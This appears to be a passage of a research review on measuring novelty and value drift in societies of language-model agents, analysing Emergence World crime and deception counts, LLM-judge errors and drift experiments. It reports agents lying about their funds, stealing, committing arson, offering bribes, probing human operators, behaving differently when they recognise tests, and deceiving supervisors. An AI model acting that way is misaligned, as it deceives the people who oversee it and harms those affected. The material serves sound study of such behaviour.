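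Depth is also a flawed measure, because a long chain can consist of trivial revisions. One TerraLingua agent kept a journal and noted that it had updated the entry to "Day 11". A journal like this adds a link to the chain with every edit, even if the agent changes only the date.

### Does complexity rule out noise?

Complexity ought to catch cases like the diary. *TerraLingua* measures it by rescaling four quantities to a common range and adding them up:

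- lexical sophistication, the average rarity of the words compared with Wikipedia
- compressed size, the length of the text after a program has removed its repetitions
- surprisal, the average of −log p over the text, where p is the probability that an older language model, GPT-2, gives each successive piece
- syntactic depth, the average number of grammatical links between a word and the root of its sentence

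Random letters would score very well on the first three measures. A word that does not occur in Wikipedia gets the maximum rarity, a compression program can barely shorten a random string, and GPT-2 gives such strings a low probability. Only syntactic depth helps somewhat to exclude them. Requiring complexity as well as novelty therefore does little to exclude noise. The lineages do most to exclude it, because agents seldom have a reason to revise gibberish.

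Surprisal under GPT-2 also cannot replace the test by Hughes and colleagues, because GPT-2 does not learn from the run. Training a model on the society's earlier artifacts would show whether those artifacts help to predict later ones.

The creativity runs had the highest complexity even though they were short. The paper attributes this to agents refining one another's work. The prompt alone may explain it, since a language model asked to be creative tends to write more elaborately from the start. If so, the first artifacts in those runs should already be more complex than those in the core runs, which one could check in the published data.

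It is also unclear whether open-endedness should require growing complexity. The paper that introduces Omega rejects this requirement, citing evidence that natural selection often favors simpler forms. In Avida, Dolson and colleagues found that when programs gained only from copying themselves faster, their complexity rose sharply and then fell as they became more efficient, but it kept rising when they could also earn processor time by solving logic problems. A society of agents that cut a forty-page constitution down to one good page would also lose complexity, and few people would call that stagnation. It seems better to report complexity alongside novelty and lineage than to require it to grow.

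### A language model as judge

The novelty scores depend on a language model judge. One advantage of TerraLingua's set-up is that the judge only reads the logs. The agents never learn their scores, so they cannot adapt their writing to raise them.

Averaging five ratings reduces random error but not bias. If random error makes single ratings vary by 0.5 points, the average of five varies by only about 0.22. But if the judge consistently rates solemn statements 0.8 points too high, averaging doesn't reduce that error. This bias is worth checking for, because "I will not be forgotten" got a 4 at step 369, and a dying agent's farewell got 4.2. The farewell falls just inside the medium range, and one extra point in one of its five ratings would have moved it to high. When only about one artifact in 500 counts as highly novel, a few such cases can change the comparison between conditions.

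The instructions to the judge also shape the results. They require a score of 0 for anything that repeats an existing theme or purpose, which partly explains why most artifacts scored 0. They limit the comparison to artifacts from earlier time steps, so two agents who write the same new thing in the same time step can both get full marks. The prompt includes the scores of earlier artifacts, so one misjudgment can influence many later ones. Late in a long run, the judge has to compare each text with thousands of others, and it may rate a copy as new if it overlooks the original.

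*TerraLingua* mentions a comparison between its judge and human assessments but gives no figures for how well they agreed. Studies of other judges give a rough idea of what to expect. *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* (2026) checks a novelty judge on 98 research ideas, half by people and half by AI. For comparison, the paper cites a similar system, the Agentic Reviewer, for which the correlation was 0.41 between two humans' scores and 0.42 between a human's scores and the language model's. The model agreed with people as well as they agreed with one another, but agreement was low in both cases, since a correlation of 0.41 means that one reviewer's ranking accounts for only about 17 percent of the variation in another's.

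Such comparisons can also make the judge look better than it is. *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* compares its judge with the combined score of several humans, but compares each human with only one other. Combining scores cancels out some of the differences between individuals. If any two reviewers correlate at 0.41, a single reviewer would correlate at about 0.53 with the average of three others, so a judge would have to reach 0.53, not 0.41, to do as well as a person. Research ideas are also longer and more carefully written than most notes in a grid world, so a judge that agrees with humans about research ideas may not agree with them about the notes.

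Language model judges also have known biases. In a 2023 study of judges that compared chatbot answers, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found that some favored answers because of their position or length, and may also have favored answers they had written themselves. TerraLingua's agents ran on a DeepSeek model and its judges were Claude models, which makes self-preference less likely. But models from different companies learn from much of the same human writing, so they may rate the same things as original.

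Researchers could measure many of these errors by planting test artifacts in the logs before the judge reads them. An exact copy or a paraphrase of an old artifact should score 0. Shuffling the list of earlier artifacts, or hiding their scores, should not change the judge's scores. Random strings would be especially informative because the instructions don't cover meaningless text. A 5 is reserved for artifacts with no meaningful overlap with earlier themes, so a judge could reasonably give gibberish either a 0 or a 5.

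### New kinds of novelty

An open-ended system may produce something that fits none of the chosen categories. Bedau and colleagues saw this emergence problem in activity statistics, but it affects every measure in this section. Chen and colleagues raise a similar objection to rigid evaluation criteria for agent societies and argue that researchers should welcome unpredictability. But random noise is also unpredictable, so without measurement researchers could not tell an inventive society from a noisy one.

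Banzhaf and colleagues make the objection more precise by classifying novelty according to how it affects the observer's model, which is the description of the system that the observer uses. Variation fits into the existing model, like a new price for an old product. Innovation adds a new type, like a new product. Emergence requires a concept that the model lacks. For example, when people first pooled their resources and formed a company, a model that included only individual traders had no concept for the result. The next company was an innovation because the concept already existed.

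In TerraLingua, another note about food would count as variation, and the first shared portal for exchanging energy would count as innovation. If a group of agents began to act as one body and make decisions that bound its members, that would be emergence. MODES would detect the group's founding document as another new component, but would not mark it as more important than a new food map.

Banzhaf and colleagues answer their own objection by arguing that classification and measurement can work together. Once an observer has sorted new components into variation, innovation and emergence, the usual statistics can track each kind separately. But someone has to keep revising the model as the run goes on, and two observers may revise it differently.

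*TerraLingua* uses a fixed list of behaviors, developed from early runs, so that conditions can be compared fairly. The list includes an "unexpected" label, with a free description, for behavior that fits no other label. A team could collect these descriptions, add a category when several describe the same thing, and rescore every run with the new list, including the old ones, so that early and late runs remain comparable. The method still depends on a reader who recognizes the new behavior as unusual, and a language model that assigned everything to familiar categories would leave the label unused.

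A finite world also limits how often emergence can make a measure inadequate. Banzhaf and colleagues point out that if each higher-level entity consists of m entities from the level below, an entity k levels up needs mᵏ of the basic ones. If m is four, a group takes 4 agents, a council of four groups takes 16, and a federation of four councils takes 64. A society of 20 agents can therefore form at most two such levels, groups and councils, if no agent belongs to two groups at once.

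## Do agents become less honest or less law-abiding over long runs?

Agents may also discover that lying or stealing benefits them. Alignment-relevant drift is a change over time in how closely agents follow the rules and standards of honesty expected of them. Establishing drift requires comparing early conduct with late conduct, because agents that commit many crimes may have behaved just as badly on the first day. It also requires comparing agents in groups with agents on their own.

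### Crimes in Emergence World

The ten agents in each Emergence World town had tools for punching, stealing credits and setting buildings on fire, acts that the tool descriptions call illegal or criminal. Akkil and colleagues counted every successful use of these tools as a crime. The table converts their totals into rates, assuming that Grok's ten agents all lived four days and GPT-5-mini's all lived seven.

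| World | Crimes | Agent-days | Crimes per agent-day | Crimes per 100 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 150 | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 40 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 70 | 0.03 | 0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 150 | 0 | 0 |

The Gemini agents committed almost four times as many crimes as the Grok agents, but only because they lived longer. Grok's rate of 4.6 crimes per agent per day is uncertain. It would be higher if some agents died early and lower if the world lasted more than four days, which is possible because the log has suspected violations on six calendar dates. The GPT-5-mini agents committed only two crimes, mostly because they did little. Two crimes at a rate of 0.4 percent of actions implies about 500 actions, compared with about 13,000 by the Gemini agents.

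The online summary reports 352 crimes in the mixed world, or roughly 3 per agent-day, but a breakdown by agent in the paper by Akkil and colleagues adds up to 237. Different definitions don't explain the gap, since the smaller figure includes at least one act of intimidation, which the official crime count leaves out. The breakdown may stop early. It lists 28 fires set by an agent called Flora, while another passage gives 56 for the whole run. On day 10 a neighbor accused Flora of burning 27 buildings, so the breakdown may end around then. If this guess is right, 352 is the better total, but the published violation rates for the mixed world all use the smaller count.

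These totals don't measure whether agents got worse over time. The Grok agents did not drift into crime, because the first punches came within hours and five agents had broken the rules by the end of the first day. The Gemini world is less clear, because the paper describes its crime count as growing almost in a straight line, which means a steady rate, while the online summary mentions escalation late in the run.

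The paper also gives daily counts from a language model judge that searched the logs for violations. The judge flagged 37 Gemini actions a day over the first eight dates and 77 a day over the last eight. But it also flags failed attempts and agents' later mentions of old crimes, so its count could rise even if the agents committed crimes at a constant rate. A daily count of successful crimes would show whether that rate rose.

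### The deception audit

Lies are harder to count than punches because no special tool records them. Akkil and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read all 70,489 logged actions from the five worlds. They checked each suspected deception against the records of credits, votes and actions. In the most common confirmed deception, an agent told others that it had no credits and would shut down, while the ledger showed that it had some. The prompt gives every agent its current balance, so most of these claims were probably deliberate.

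| World | Suspected deceptions | False claims of poverty | Other confirmed falsehoods | Declared experiments | Wrongly flagged | Impossible to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 29 | 18 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 28 | 7 | 5 | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Gemini | 16 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Grok | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Claude world, which had no crimes, had the most confirmed lies. Its lead over the Grok world mostly disappears when lies are counted per agent-day. The Claude agents made about 0.12 false claims of poverty per agent-day, and the Grok agents made at least 0.10 if none of them lived past day four. The count also depends on audience size, since a claim sent to five neighbors counts five times. All 29 flags in the Claude world come from about six episodes.

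The eleven experiments are a borderline case of dishonesty. Claude agents agreed to spread a claim they knew to be false in order to see how the others would respond. Akkil and colleagues exclude these cases by definition, although any resident who believed the claim was still misled.

In the Claude world, the judge flagged nothing on the first nine dates, and all 29 flags fall on the last eight. If six episodes were scattered at random over the 17 dates, the chance that all would fall on the last eight is about 1 percent. This is the study's strongest evidence that honesty declined during a run, but it is still weak, because the pattern was found only after looking at the data and one successful lie may prompt the next. The agents may also have had more credits earlier on, and so less reason to beg.

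One possible reason that agents that never steal still lie about money is that they follow written rules more closely than unwritten ones. Akkil and colleagues list deception among the acts their world prohibits, but the prompt and founding constitution they publish contain no general ban on lying. Adding one to the prompt would be an easy way to test this explanation.

The audit also shows that a language model judge can be unreliable. The records confirmed 12 of the judge's 28 flags in the mixed world, contradicted 7, and contained no evidence on the other 9. The judge therefore overstated the number of lies by a factor of between 1.3 (if all 9 were lies) and 2.3 (if none were). It repeatedly flagged agents that had truthfully reported a theft or a fire, so a monitoring system built on it would have punished witnesses. It also flagged open offers to pay for votes as lies, which accounts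 for all four flags against Claude agents in the mixed world.

The judge must have missed some lies too. It read the log in batches of 50 actions and saw at most 300 characters of detail for each action, so it could not detect a lie that depended on something said days earlier. When a batch failed to process, the software recorded all 50 actions as clean. The judge belongs to the same model family as the agents in the Gemini world, which may have made it more lenient toward them.

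A false statement is not always a lie. Lux was an expected newcomer that never appeared, but the town hall's records listed its creation as complete. The audit still counts a claim about Lux as a fabrication. Another agent, Genome, tried to send a credit, but the transfer failed for lack of funds. Two seconds later, Genome announced that it had sent the credit. It may have lied, or it may not have noticed the failure.

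Agents often made corrupt offers, but few led to an exchange. The Grok agents alone offered to trade something for a vote about 25 times and offered five bribes. Across all worlds, the records confirm only two completed vote trades, one of which was later refunded, and no bribes.

### Does company change conduct?

Akkil and colleagues argue that an agent's conduct depends partly on the other agents around it. They compare how often each model broke the rules among copies of itself and in the mixed world.

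| Model | Violations per 100 actions, alone | Violations per 100 actions, mixed | Agents in mixed world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3 | 4.2 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6 | 0.4 | 3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0.04 | 2 |

The Claude result has received the most emphasis. The online summary says that Claude agents "adopted coercive tactics like intimidation and theft" when they shared a society with agents running other models. This refers to three acts out of 8,168, all by one Claude agent, Kade, against another agent, Flora. On day 10, after Flora had burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. The paper records no other violations by Kade and none by Lovely, the other Claude agent.

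That looks more like retaliation than gradually adopting bad norms. Nobody burned anything in the Claude world, so Kade never faced the same provocation there. We can't tell from this comparison whether living among arsonists changed Kade or whether a Claude agent would have reacted the same way on its first day. To find out, researchers could put one Claude agent among scripted neighbors who burn its home on day 1 in some runs and on day 10 in others.

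The drop in Grok's rate is a much larger effect. At their old rate, the three Grok agents would have committed about 105 violations in the mixed world. They committed 10, and one agent was responsible for nine of those. But one crime can lead to others, so the drop is less conclusive than it seems. In the Grok world, the agent Blackbox punched Anchor, Anchor hit back, and within 90 minutes Flora had robbed Anchor. A neighbor that does not hit back could prevent a long series of crimes without changing any agent's disposition.

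Akkil and colleagues attribute the drop to the restraining influence of a low-violation majority among the ten agents. But elsewhere in the paper, they praise the Claude pair for working steadily among a "high-violation majority" of the same ten.

Grok's roles also differed between the two worlds. In the Grok world, it played all ten characters, including a conflict mediator whose instructions call for "physical confrontations" and a resource strategist told to reward allies or destabilize rivals. In the mixed world, Gemini played those two characters, while Grok played the scientist, the engineer and the intelligence specialist. The paper does not compare Grok's behavior in those three roles across the two worlds, which would be the fair comparison.

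Akkil and colleagues report that Kade broke the rules in 3.6 percent of its actions when it ran on Grok in the Grok world, and in 0.07 percent when it ran on Claude in the mixed world. That supports their view that the model matters more than the role, although Kade's neighbors had changed too. But the three Gemini agents in the mixed world broke the rules in 7.8, 3.1 and 0.6 percent of their actions. Since rates can differ thirteenfold among agents that share a model and a town, an average over two or three agents is weak evidence about the model.

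Agents that die early contribute no data to the later days, which also makes change over time harder to measure, and the paper presents one run per condition. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025), a review whose revised text covers these results, calls them exploratory and recommends replicating them systematically on other platforms.

### Social drift in controlled experiments

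Smaller experiments can include the control that Emergence World lacks. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026), ten agents, each assigned a firm opinion for or against subsidies for electric cars, discussed the subject for 20 rounds. After each round, every agent answered the same six-item questionnaire. In control runs, the agents answered it just as often but never heard from one another.

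In this experiment, discussion changed the positions agents stated, but the effect depended on the model. Without discussion, every agent from the five models tested stayed on its assigned side. With discussion, only 60 percent of Claude Opus 5 agents did. GPT-5.6 Sol agents also moved closer together, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash agents remained in two camps.

The control matters because agents' opinions can also shift without discussion. In another version, where the agents had milder views, the spread of opinion among Claude Opus 5 agents fell from 0.47 to 0.16 with discussion and to 0.14 without it. Someone who saw only the result with discussion would have attributed the drop to peer pressure, when it came from the model itself.

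However, Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues measured how well agents kept to an assigned opinion, not whether they stayed honest or followed rules. An agent can change its mind about car subsidies after hearing good arguments without becoming less honest or less law-abiding.

A larger study, *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, found little drift. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) created 1,200 characters with values taken from real answers to the World Values Survey and paired them for about 4,000 conversations. Each agent kept a summary of its past discussions. Only 2 to 7 percent of the characters drifted from their assigned values, but more than half never expressed those values at all. The characters averaged fewer than seven conversations each, so the study may have missed slower drift. Two of the three models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are also old by now. A researcher who tested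 these characters only at the end would have mistaken most of the initial failures for drift.

Games in which agents' interests conflict are a closer test of rule-keeping. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) had three agents repeatedly play games in which each could gain at the others' expense. Agents with no special instructions became more antisocial as they played. Repeating the system prompt (an agent's standing instructions) often made this worse, which is evidence against the simple explanation that agents misbehave because they lose track of their instructions in a long conversation. Reinforcing traits that the model already had worked better than repeating the prompt.

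Agents can also drift suddenly. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) treats each agent's choice as a balance between its own bias and the pull of the majority. Across nine models, the researchers found that agents that behave well individually can get stuck in a bad collective state, and that a few hostile agents can permanently tip a population into it.

A toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose one agent in ten always keeps a rule. Each of the others looks at three random agents every round and does what most of them did. If a share x of the population breaks the rule now, the share in the next round is

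x′ = 0.9 × (3x² − 2x³)

When x, the share of agents breaking the rule, starts at 0.6, it falls to 0.58 and then 0.56, and rule-breaking dies out. When x starts at 0.7, it slowly climbs to 0.83 and stays there. The tipping point is two thirds, and a temporary push past it has a permanent effect, even after whoever caused it has left. A smaller push is enough if agents already lean slightly toward breaking the rule. These results assume that one agent in ten always keeps the rule. If one in eight does, the stable state at 0.83 disappears and the population recovers from any starting point.

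How readily agents conform to a majority also depends on who is in it. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that agents are more likely to adopt a unanimous majority's wrong answer when the majority belongs to their own group, and less likely when it consists of outsiders. If agents treat copies of their own model as their group, populations that mix models might resist some kinds of drift better than single-model populations.

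A peaceful society may therefore be able to withstand disruption, or it may never have faced any. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) finds that similar levels of cooperation can rest on different processes, such as shared expectations or the choice of partners, and that these processes respond differently to disruption. The researchers introduced uncooperative agents at round 10 or round 20 and tracked the others for the next five rounds. Researchers could run a similar test on the Claude world by adding a thief halfway through.

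### Single agents over long tasks

Agents can also drift from their goals when working alone. Arike and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, gave agents a goal and then exposed them to competing goals, in some cases over more than 100,000 tokens. All the agents drifted to some degree when the task was long and the pressure from competing goals was strong. The researchers found evidence that agents increasingly continue patterns in their earlier text, which would make a first lapse more dangerous than later ones.

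Most newer models drift less. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested agents that had to maximize a fictional hedge fund's profits, and most of the latest models kept to that goal under the same kind of pressure. But when the researchers gave them the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued in the same direction. This matters for societies where agents inherit notes, memories or unfinished work.

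Short tests don't reliably predict how honest a model will be on long tasks. *LH-Deception* (2025) placed 11 models in long series of connected tasks under a simulated supervisor. Some models that appeared honest on short tests deceived the supervisor substantially over the series, often through a chain of escalating falsehoods. The supervisor's trust declined even when the work still looked good.

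*Agent Drift* (2026) projects that drift becomes detectable after a median of 73 interactions and then speeds up. These figures come from a simulation of 847 workflows, not from observations of working agents, so they depend on what the simulation assumed about drift.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, the forum for AI agents, offers far more data but much less control. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* cites a study by Jiang and colleagues that classified 27 percent of 44,000 posts as harmful and found higher risks in discussions about governance. *When Agents Talk* (2026) identifies 74 kinds of malicious activity and describes two spam campaigns. Neither the 27 percent nor the count of 74 measures drift, because neither shows whether behavior changed over time.

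It is also unclear how much of this the agents came up with, because people set up the accounts and can tell an agent to post spam. *Form Without Function* (2026), which analyzes 1.3 million posts, therefore separates harmful content that follows instructions from harmful content that the models produced on their own. Without this step, misconduct by a few owners can look like moral decline among thousands of agents.

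Some evidence points the other way. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) examines replies to posts that tell other agents to do something, which made up about 18 percent of 39,026 posts. Risky instructions attracted more replies that warned against them or invoked a norm, and toxic replies were rare. The data do not show whether any agent followed the instructions or heeded the warnings. Li and colleagues found that Moltbook agents hardly influence one another, which suggests that many of the warnings, and many of the risky instructions, had no effect.

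*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) makes the most pessimistic claim, that safety must decay in any isolated society whose agents keep evolving through their own interactions. In its formal model, the probability of safe behavior shrinks as the system moves away from human values. The argument may hold for a closed system that continually learns from its own output, but Moltbook is a poor test of it because people keep adding agents and changing their instructions. The paper's analysis of Moltbook is also purely qualitative, so it can illustrate a kind of failure but cannot show that the failure became more common.

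### From simulated towns to real deployments

The crime figures from Emergence World are probably a poor guide to how agents would behave at work. Akkil and colleagues deliberately included tools for violence and arson to create moral dilemmas, and a company's purchasing agent would have no such tools. The prompt also urges a "bias toward action" and lists punching and intimidation among the ways to raise an agent's influence, though it adds that violence is criminal. The description of the arson tool reserves it for a character "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos", which reads like an instruction for playing a role.

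The deception results may carry over better to deployed agents, because lying needs no special tool. An agent that competes for computing time or money could exaggerate its needs, as the Claude agents did. A company can use the same remedy and compare the agent's claims with its accounts.

Models better than the cheap ones in Emergence World might behave differently, but it isn't safe to assume they would be steadier. Recent models resisted direct pressure in the hedge fund experiment, but in the discussions about car subsidies, the newer Claude Opus 5 gave in while the older GPT-4.1 did not.

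A deeper problem is that models may suspect they are being tested. The first line of the Emergence World prompt describes the agent as an AI in "an agent civilization". One agent, Mira, began testing whether its billboard posts could influence the human operators. The study did not measure how many agents suspected that someone was evaluating their conduct.

Tests of related models suggest that the number could be large. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Claude Opus 4.6, a larger relative of the model in the Claude world, correctly recognized evaluations 80 percent of the time but mentioned this in only 2.3 percent of interactions. Reading the agents' messages would therefore miss most cases of such recognition. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible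 to monitor are weakening.

A model's awareness that it is being tested matters only if it changes the model's behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, which used readings of the model's internal states. In 43 percent of the transcripts, awareness of being tested appeared to shape a substantive choice, up from 32 percent for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic said little about whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

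An agent that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would, while one that thinks the town is a game may see no harm in burning it down. However, in Masumori and Ikegami's small experiment, GPT-4o attacked less often when the prompt described the situation as a game. Because test awareness could change behavior in either direction, researchers cannot correct the Emergence World figures for it by simply adjusting them up or down.

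An agent's misconduct can be harmful even when the agent believes its setting is simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which a model being tested by AISI tried to attack real people outside the test. In replications, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad conduct as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. On that view, the fires in the Gemini world count against its agents whatever they believed about the town, and the lack of crime in the Claude world is less reassuring if its agents suspected that someone was watching.

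## What do measures of persistence and novelty reveal about drift in agents' values?

Survival and good behavior don't always go together in a society of agents. Akkil and colleagues started the four single-model worlds of Emergence World from the same state, and each ended with a different combination of survival or extinction and good or bad behavior. The table gives the number of crimes in parentheses.

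| | Few crimes | Many crimes |
|---|---|---|
| All ten agents survived | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0) | Gemini 3 Flash (683) |
| All ten agents died | GPT-5-mini (2) | Grok 4.1 Fast (183) |

Four cases are enough to show that an agent society does not need order to survive and that order does not guarantee survival, but they can't show that conduct and survival are unrelated. If the two were independent, and each outcome were as likely as not, four worlds would produce all four combinations of good or bad conduct with survival or collapse about 9 percent of the time. If good conduct went with survival, and bad conduct with collapse, in 80 percent of worlds, this would still happen about 4 percent of the time. A real test would need many more models. More runs of the same models would add little, because each model's world turned out much the same whenever the researchers repeated it.

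The table also depends on the measure of conduct. The Claude world had no crimes but the most confirmed lies, so sorting the worlds by honesty would put it in the other column.

### Who is left and who has changed

Deaths can change a society's average conduct even if every agent behaves exactly as before. An equation that George Price published in 1970 separates a change in who is present from a change within individuals or their successors. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, gives it in this form:

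Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

Here z is an agent's value on some trait, such as the percentage of its actions that break a rule, and Δz̄ is the change in the population's average. An agent's w is its share of the later population divided by its share of the earlier one, so it is zero for an agent that dies without successors. Δz is the later value of the agent or its successors minus the agent's earlier value. The covariance is the selection term, which is positive when agents with high values survive or multiply more than others. The last term, called transmission, covers changes within agents and between parents and offspring.

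In an invented example, two of ten agents break rules in 8 percent of their actions and the other eight never do, so the average is 1.6 percent. Seven agents then die, and the three survivors include both rule-breakers. The average is now 16/3, or 5.3 percent, although no agent's behavior has changed. Each survivor went from a tenth of the population to a third, so its w is 3.33. The average of w × z over the original ten is (3.33 × 8 + 3.33 × 8)/10 = 5.33, and subtracting the old average gives a selection term of 3.73 percentage points. The transmission term is zero because each survivor's z stayed the same.

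Suppose the survivors do change. The two rule-breakers improve from 8 to 5 percent, and the third agent slips from 0 to 2 percent, so the new average is 4 percent. Selection still contributes 3.73 points, and transmission contributes 3.33 × (−3 − 3 + 2)/10 = −1.33 points, for a total rise of 2.4. An observer who tracked only the average would conclude that the agents were getting worse, even though the survivors had improved on balance.

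The "selection" here could be due to chance rather than to any survival benefit from breaking rules. If the seven deaths were random, both rule-breakers would be among the three survivors one time in 15. To remove such luck, Gardner replaces each agent's actual w with its expected value over all the ways things could have gone, which in practice would take many runs to estimate. The equation is also an identity, so it describes a change that has already happened and can't predict the next one.

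Applying it to Emergence World would be new, and the mixed world is a good candidate. Crime there rose quickly and then leveled off, which Akkil and colleagues attribute to either saturation or growing restraint. But seven of the ten agents died, and two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, had committed 216 of the 237 crimes in the breakdown by agent. If either died around the time crime leveled off, much of the apparent restraint would come from a change in which agents were still alive. The researchers have released their logs, so anyone could compare the dates.

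Published applications deal with related problems. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) applies the equation to the training of a small language model. The "population" consists of question-answer pairs, and w is the factor by which a training step changes the probability of an answer. The model solved multiple-choice arithmetic problems that came with another person's suggested answer, and the researchers rewarded only correct answers. They tracked how much wrong suggestions swayed the model, and over 100 training steps the summed selection terms closely matched the measured change. Since the equation is true by definition, the match mainly shows that they could estimate its terms from samples. They can still use the equation to detect when a trait "hitchhikes", meaning that it spreads because it accompanies rewarded answers, even though the trait itself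 is not rewarded.

The same thing happened to a population of agents in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. In one condition, agents paid for every token they wrote but nothing for wrong answers. Over 25 rounds, average token use fell from 309 to 160, and accuracy fell from 37 to 10 percent. The agents had no memory, got no feedback and never saw the payment rule, so none of them had learned to be careless. Agents that wrote less also answered less accurately (the correlation between length and accuracy was 0.82), so when the market removed agents that spent more on tokens, it also removed accurate ones. The surviving prompts included instructions such as "Silence is mandatory". The researchers did not use the Price equation, but they tracked every line of descent and published the data, so others could calculate how much of the fall came from selection and how much from changes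 to the prompts.

The changes agents make when they copy can matter more than which agents they copy. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* (Nettle, 2020) simulates 1,000 singers who learn songs from the previous generation. In one version, singers with simple songs attract more learners. In another, learners choose teachers at random but forget details, and so simplify what they hear. In the last, singers with complicated songs attract more learners, but forgetting outweighs their advantage. Songs become simpler in all three versions, along almost identical curves. Similarly, if a society's messages become steadily more flattering, selection need not be the cause. The language model may make each message slightly warmer than the one it answers.

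Selection can also work in opposite directions within and between groups. *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (2026) splits the selection term into these two parts for a simulated population, in which an agent's descendants include those who imitate it. Suppose one town has eight honest and two dishonest agents, and another has two honest and eight dishonest ones. The first town grows to ten honest and four dishonest agents, while the second shrinks to one honest and five dishonest. The honest share fell in both towns but rose from 50 to 55 percent in the whole population, because the more honest town grew. Competition between the towns raised the overall share by 12 percentage points and competition within them lowered it by 7, so honesty would start to decline if the towns stopped competing.

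### Rules and lies as components

Researchers can also track rules instead of agents. Zhong, Frey and Hilbert (2022) did this in *Quantifying the selective, stochastic, and complementary drives of the institutional evolution* for communities of human Minecraft players, whose administrators install small programs that enforce rules, for example by protecting property or giving moderators more control. They applied the Price equation to the share of each type of rule, measuring success by growth in membership. They found strong selection for administrative and information rules, but the equation's remaining term reduced the share of administrative rules.

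Zhong and colleagues point out that a positive selection term could mean either that such rules help communities grow or that growing communities install more of them. They also excluded about 70,000 servers that lasted less than a month, which might have been the best evidence of which rules fail. They call the remaining term "stochastic", although Nettle's example of forgetful singers shows that it can produce steady change in one direction.

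A law that language model agents write may have no effect, whereas a rule installed in Minecraft is enforced automatically. Akkil and colleagues say that their count of constitutional articles does not measure compliance. Activity counters that track use could help, since Bedau and colleagues hold that an innovation makes a difference only if it "persists and continues to be used". The set-up in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) already provides part of the record these counters would need. Its agents propose norms in ordinary language and vote on them, and the program announces the adopted norm to everyone before the next round, so each norm has a known origin and a known period in force.

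We still need to decide what counts as use. Suppose agents pass a law that borrowers must repay within a day. They had repaid 30 of the previous 40 loans that quickly, and they repay 36 of the next 40. Counting every prompt repayment would credit the law with 36 uses, but about 30 of those would probably have happened anyway. A sensible counter would include only occasions when an agent could have broken the rule, and would subtract the compliance expected at the earlier rate. Otherwise the GPT-5-mini agents, which hardly did anything, would be credited with following the ban on arson. Citations and punishments should have separate counters, because agents may never mention a rule that they all take for granted.

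A component can also be a deceptive tactic, such as falsely claiming to have no credits. If false claims spread much further in the real society than in almost every neutral shadow, where agents copy tactics at random, the tactic may be spreading because it benefits the agents that use it, or it may be a habit of the model. The Grok agents kept offering to trade votes although almost none of their offers led to an exchange, so agents can keep using a tactic that seldom succeeds.

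A direct experiment would be more convincing. The harness could block half of all gifts of credits at random, whether or not the request was honest. If agents repeat the lies that worked and drop those that failed, lying spreads because it earns credits. There is already some evidence that deception can be profitable. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* cites a study by Ying and colleagues in which agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions. The agents came to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts by doing so. That change would appear in the transmission term of the Price equation, since the agents themselves changed.

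Whether breaking rules helps agents leave successors also depends on their users. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models copies of an agent that must choose between completing a task and keeping a rule of conduct, while users reward one or the other. In the simplest model of this type, all copies face the same situation in each generation, and those that make the unrewarded choice leave no successors. If users reward breaking the rule 70 percent of the time, the fastest-growing line is one whose copies break it 70 percent of the time. A line that always breaks the rule dies out the first time users reward keeping it. Selection therefore need not lead a population to always keep the rule or always break it, and a steady mixture does not prove that selection is absent.

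### Rule-keeping as a limit

Viability theory studies whether a system can stay within its limits, and researchers could make rule-keeping one of those limits, alongside energy. Suppose an agent has five hours of energy left and no credits. The next grant is eight hours away, nobody will help, and a neighbor has credits that the agent could steal. The agent can survive only by stealing, so its state is inside the viability kernel for energy but outside the kernel for energy and rule-keeping combined.

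This calculation would show whether a world's rules forced agents to choose between crime and death. A theft by an agent with no honest way to survive is weaker evidence about its values than a theft by an agent with credits to spare. Arson could not be necessary for survival in Emergence World, because burning a building brings no energy.

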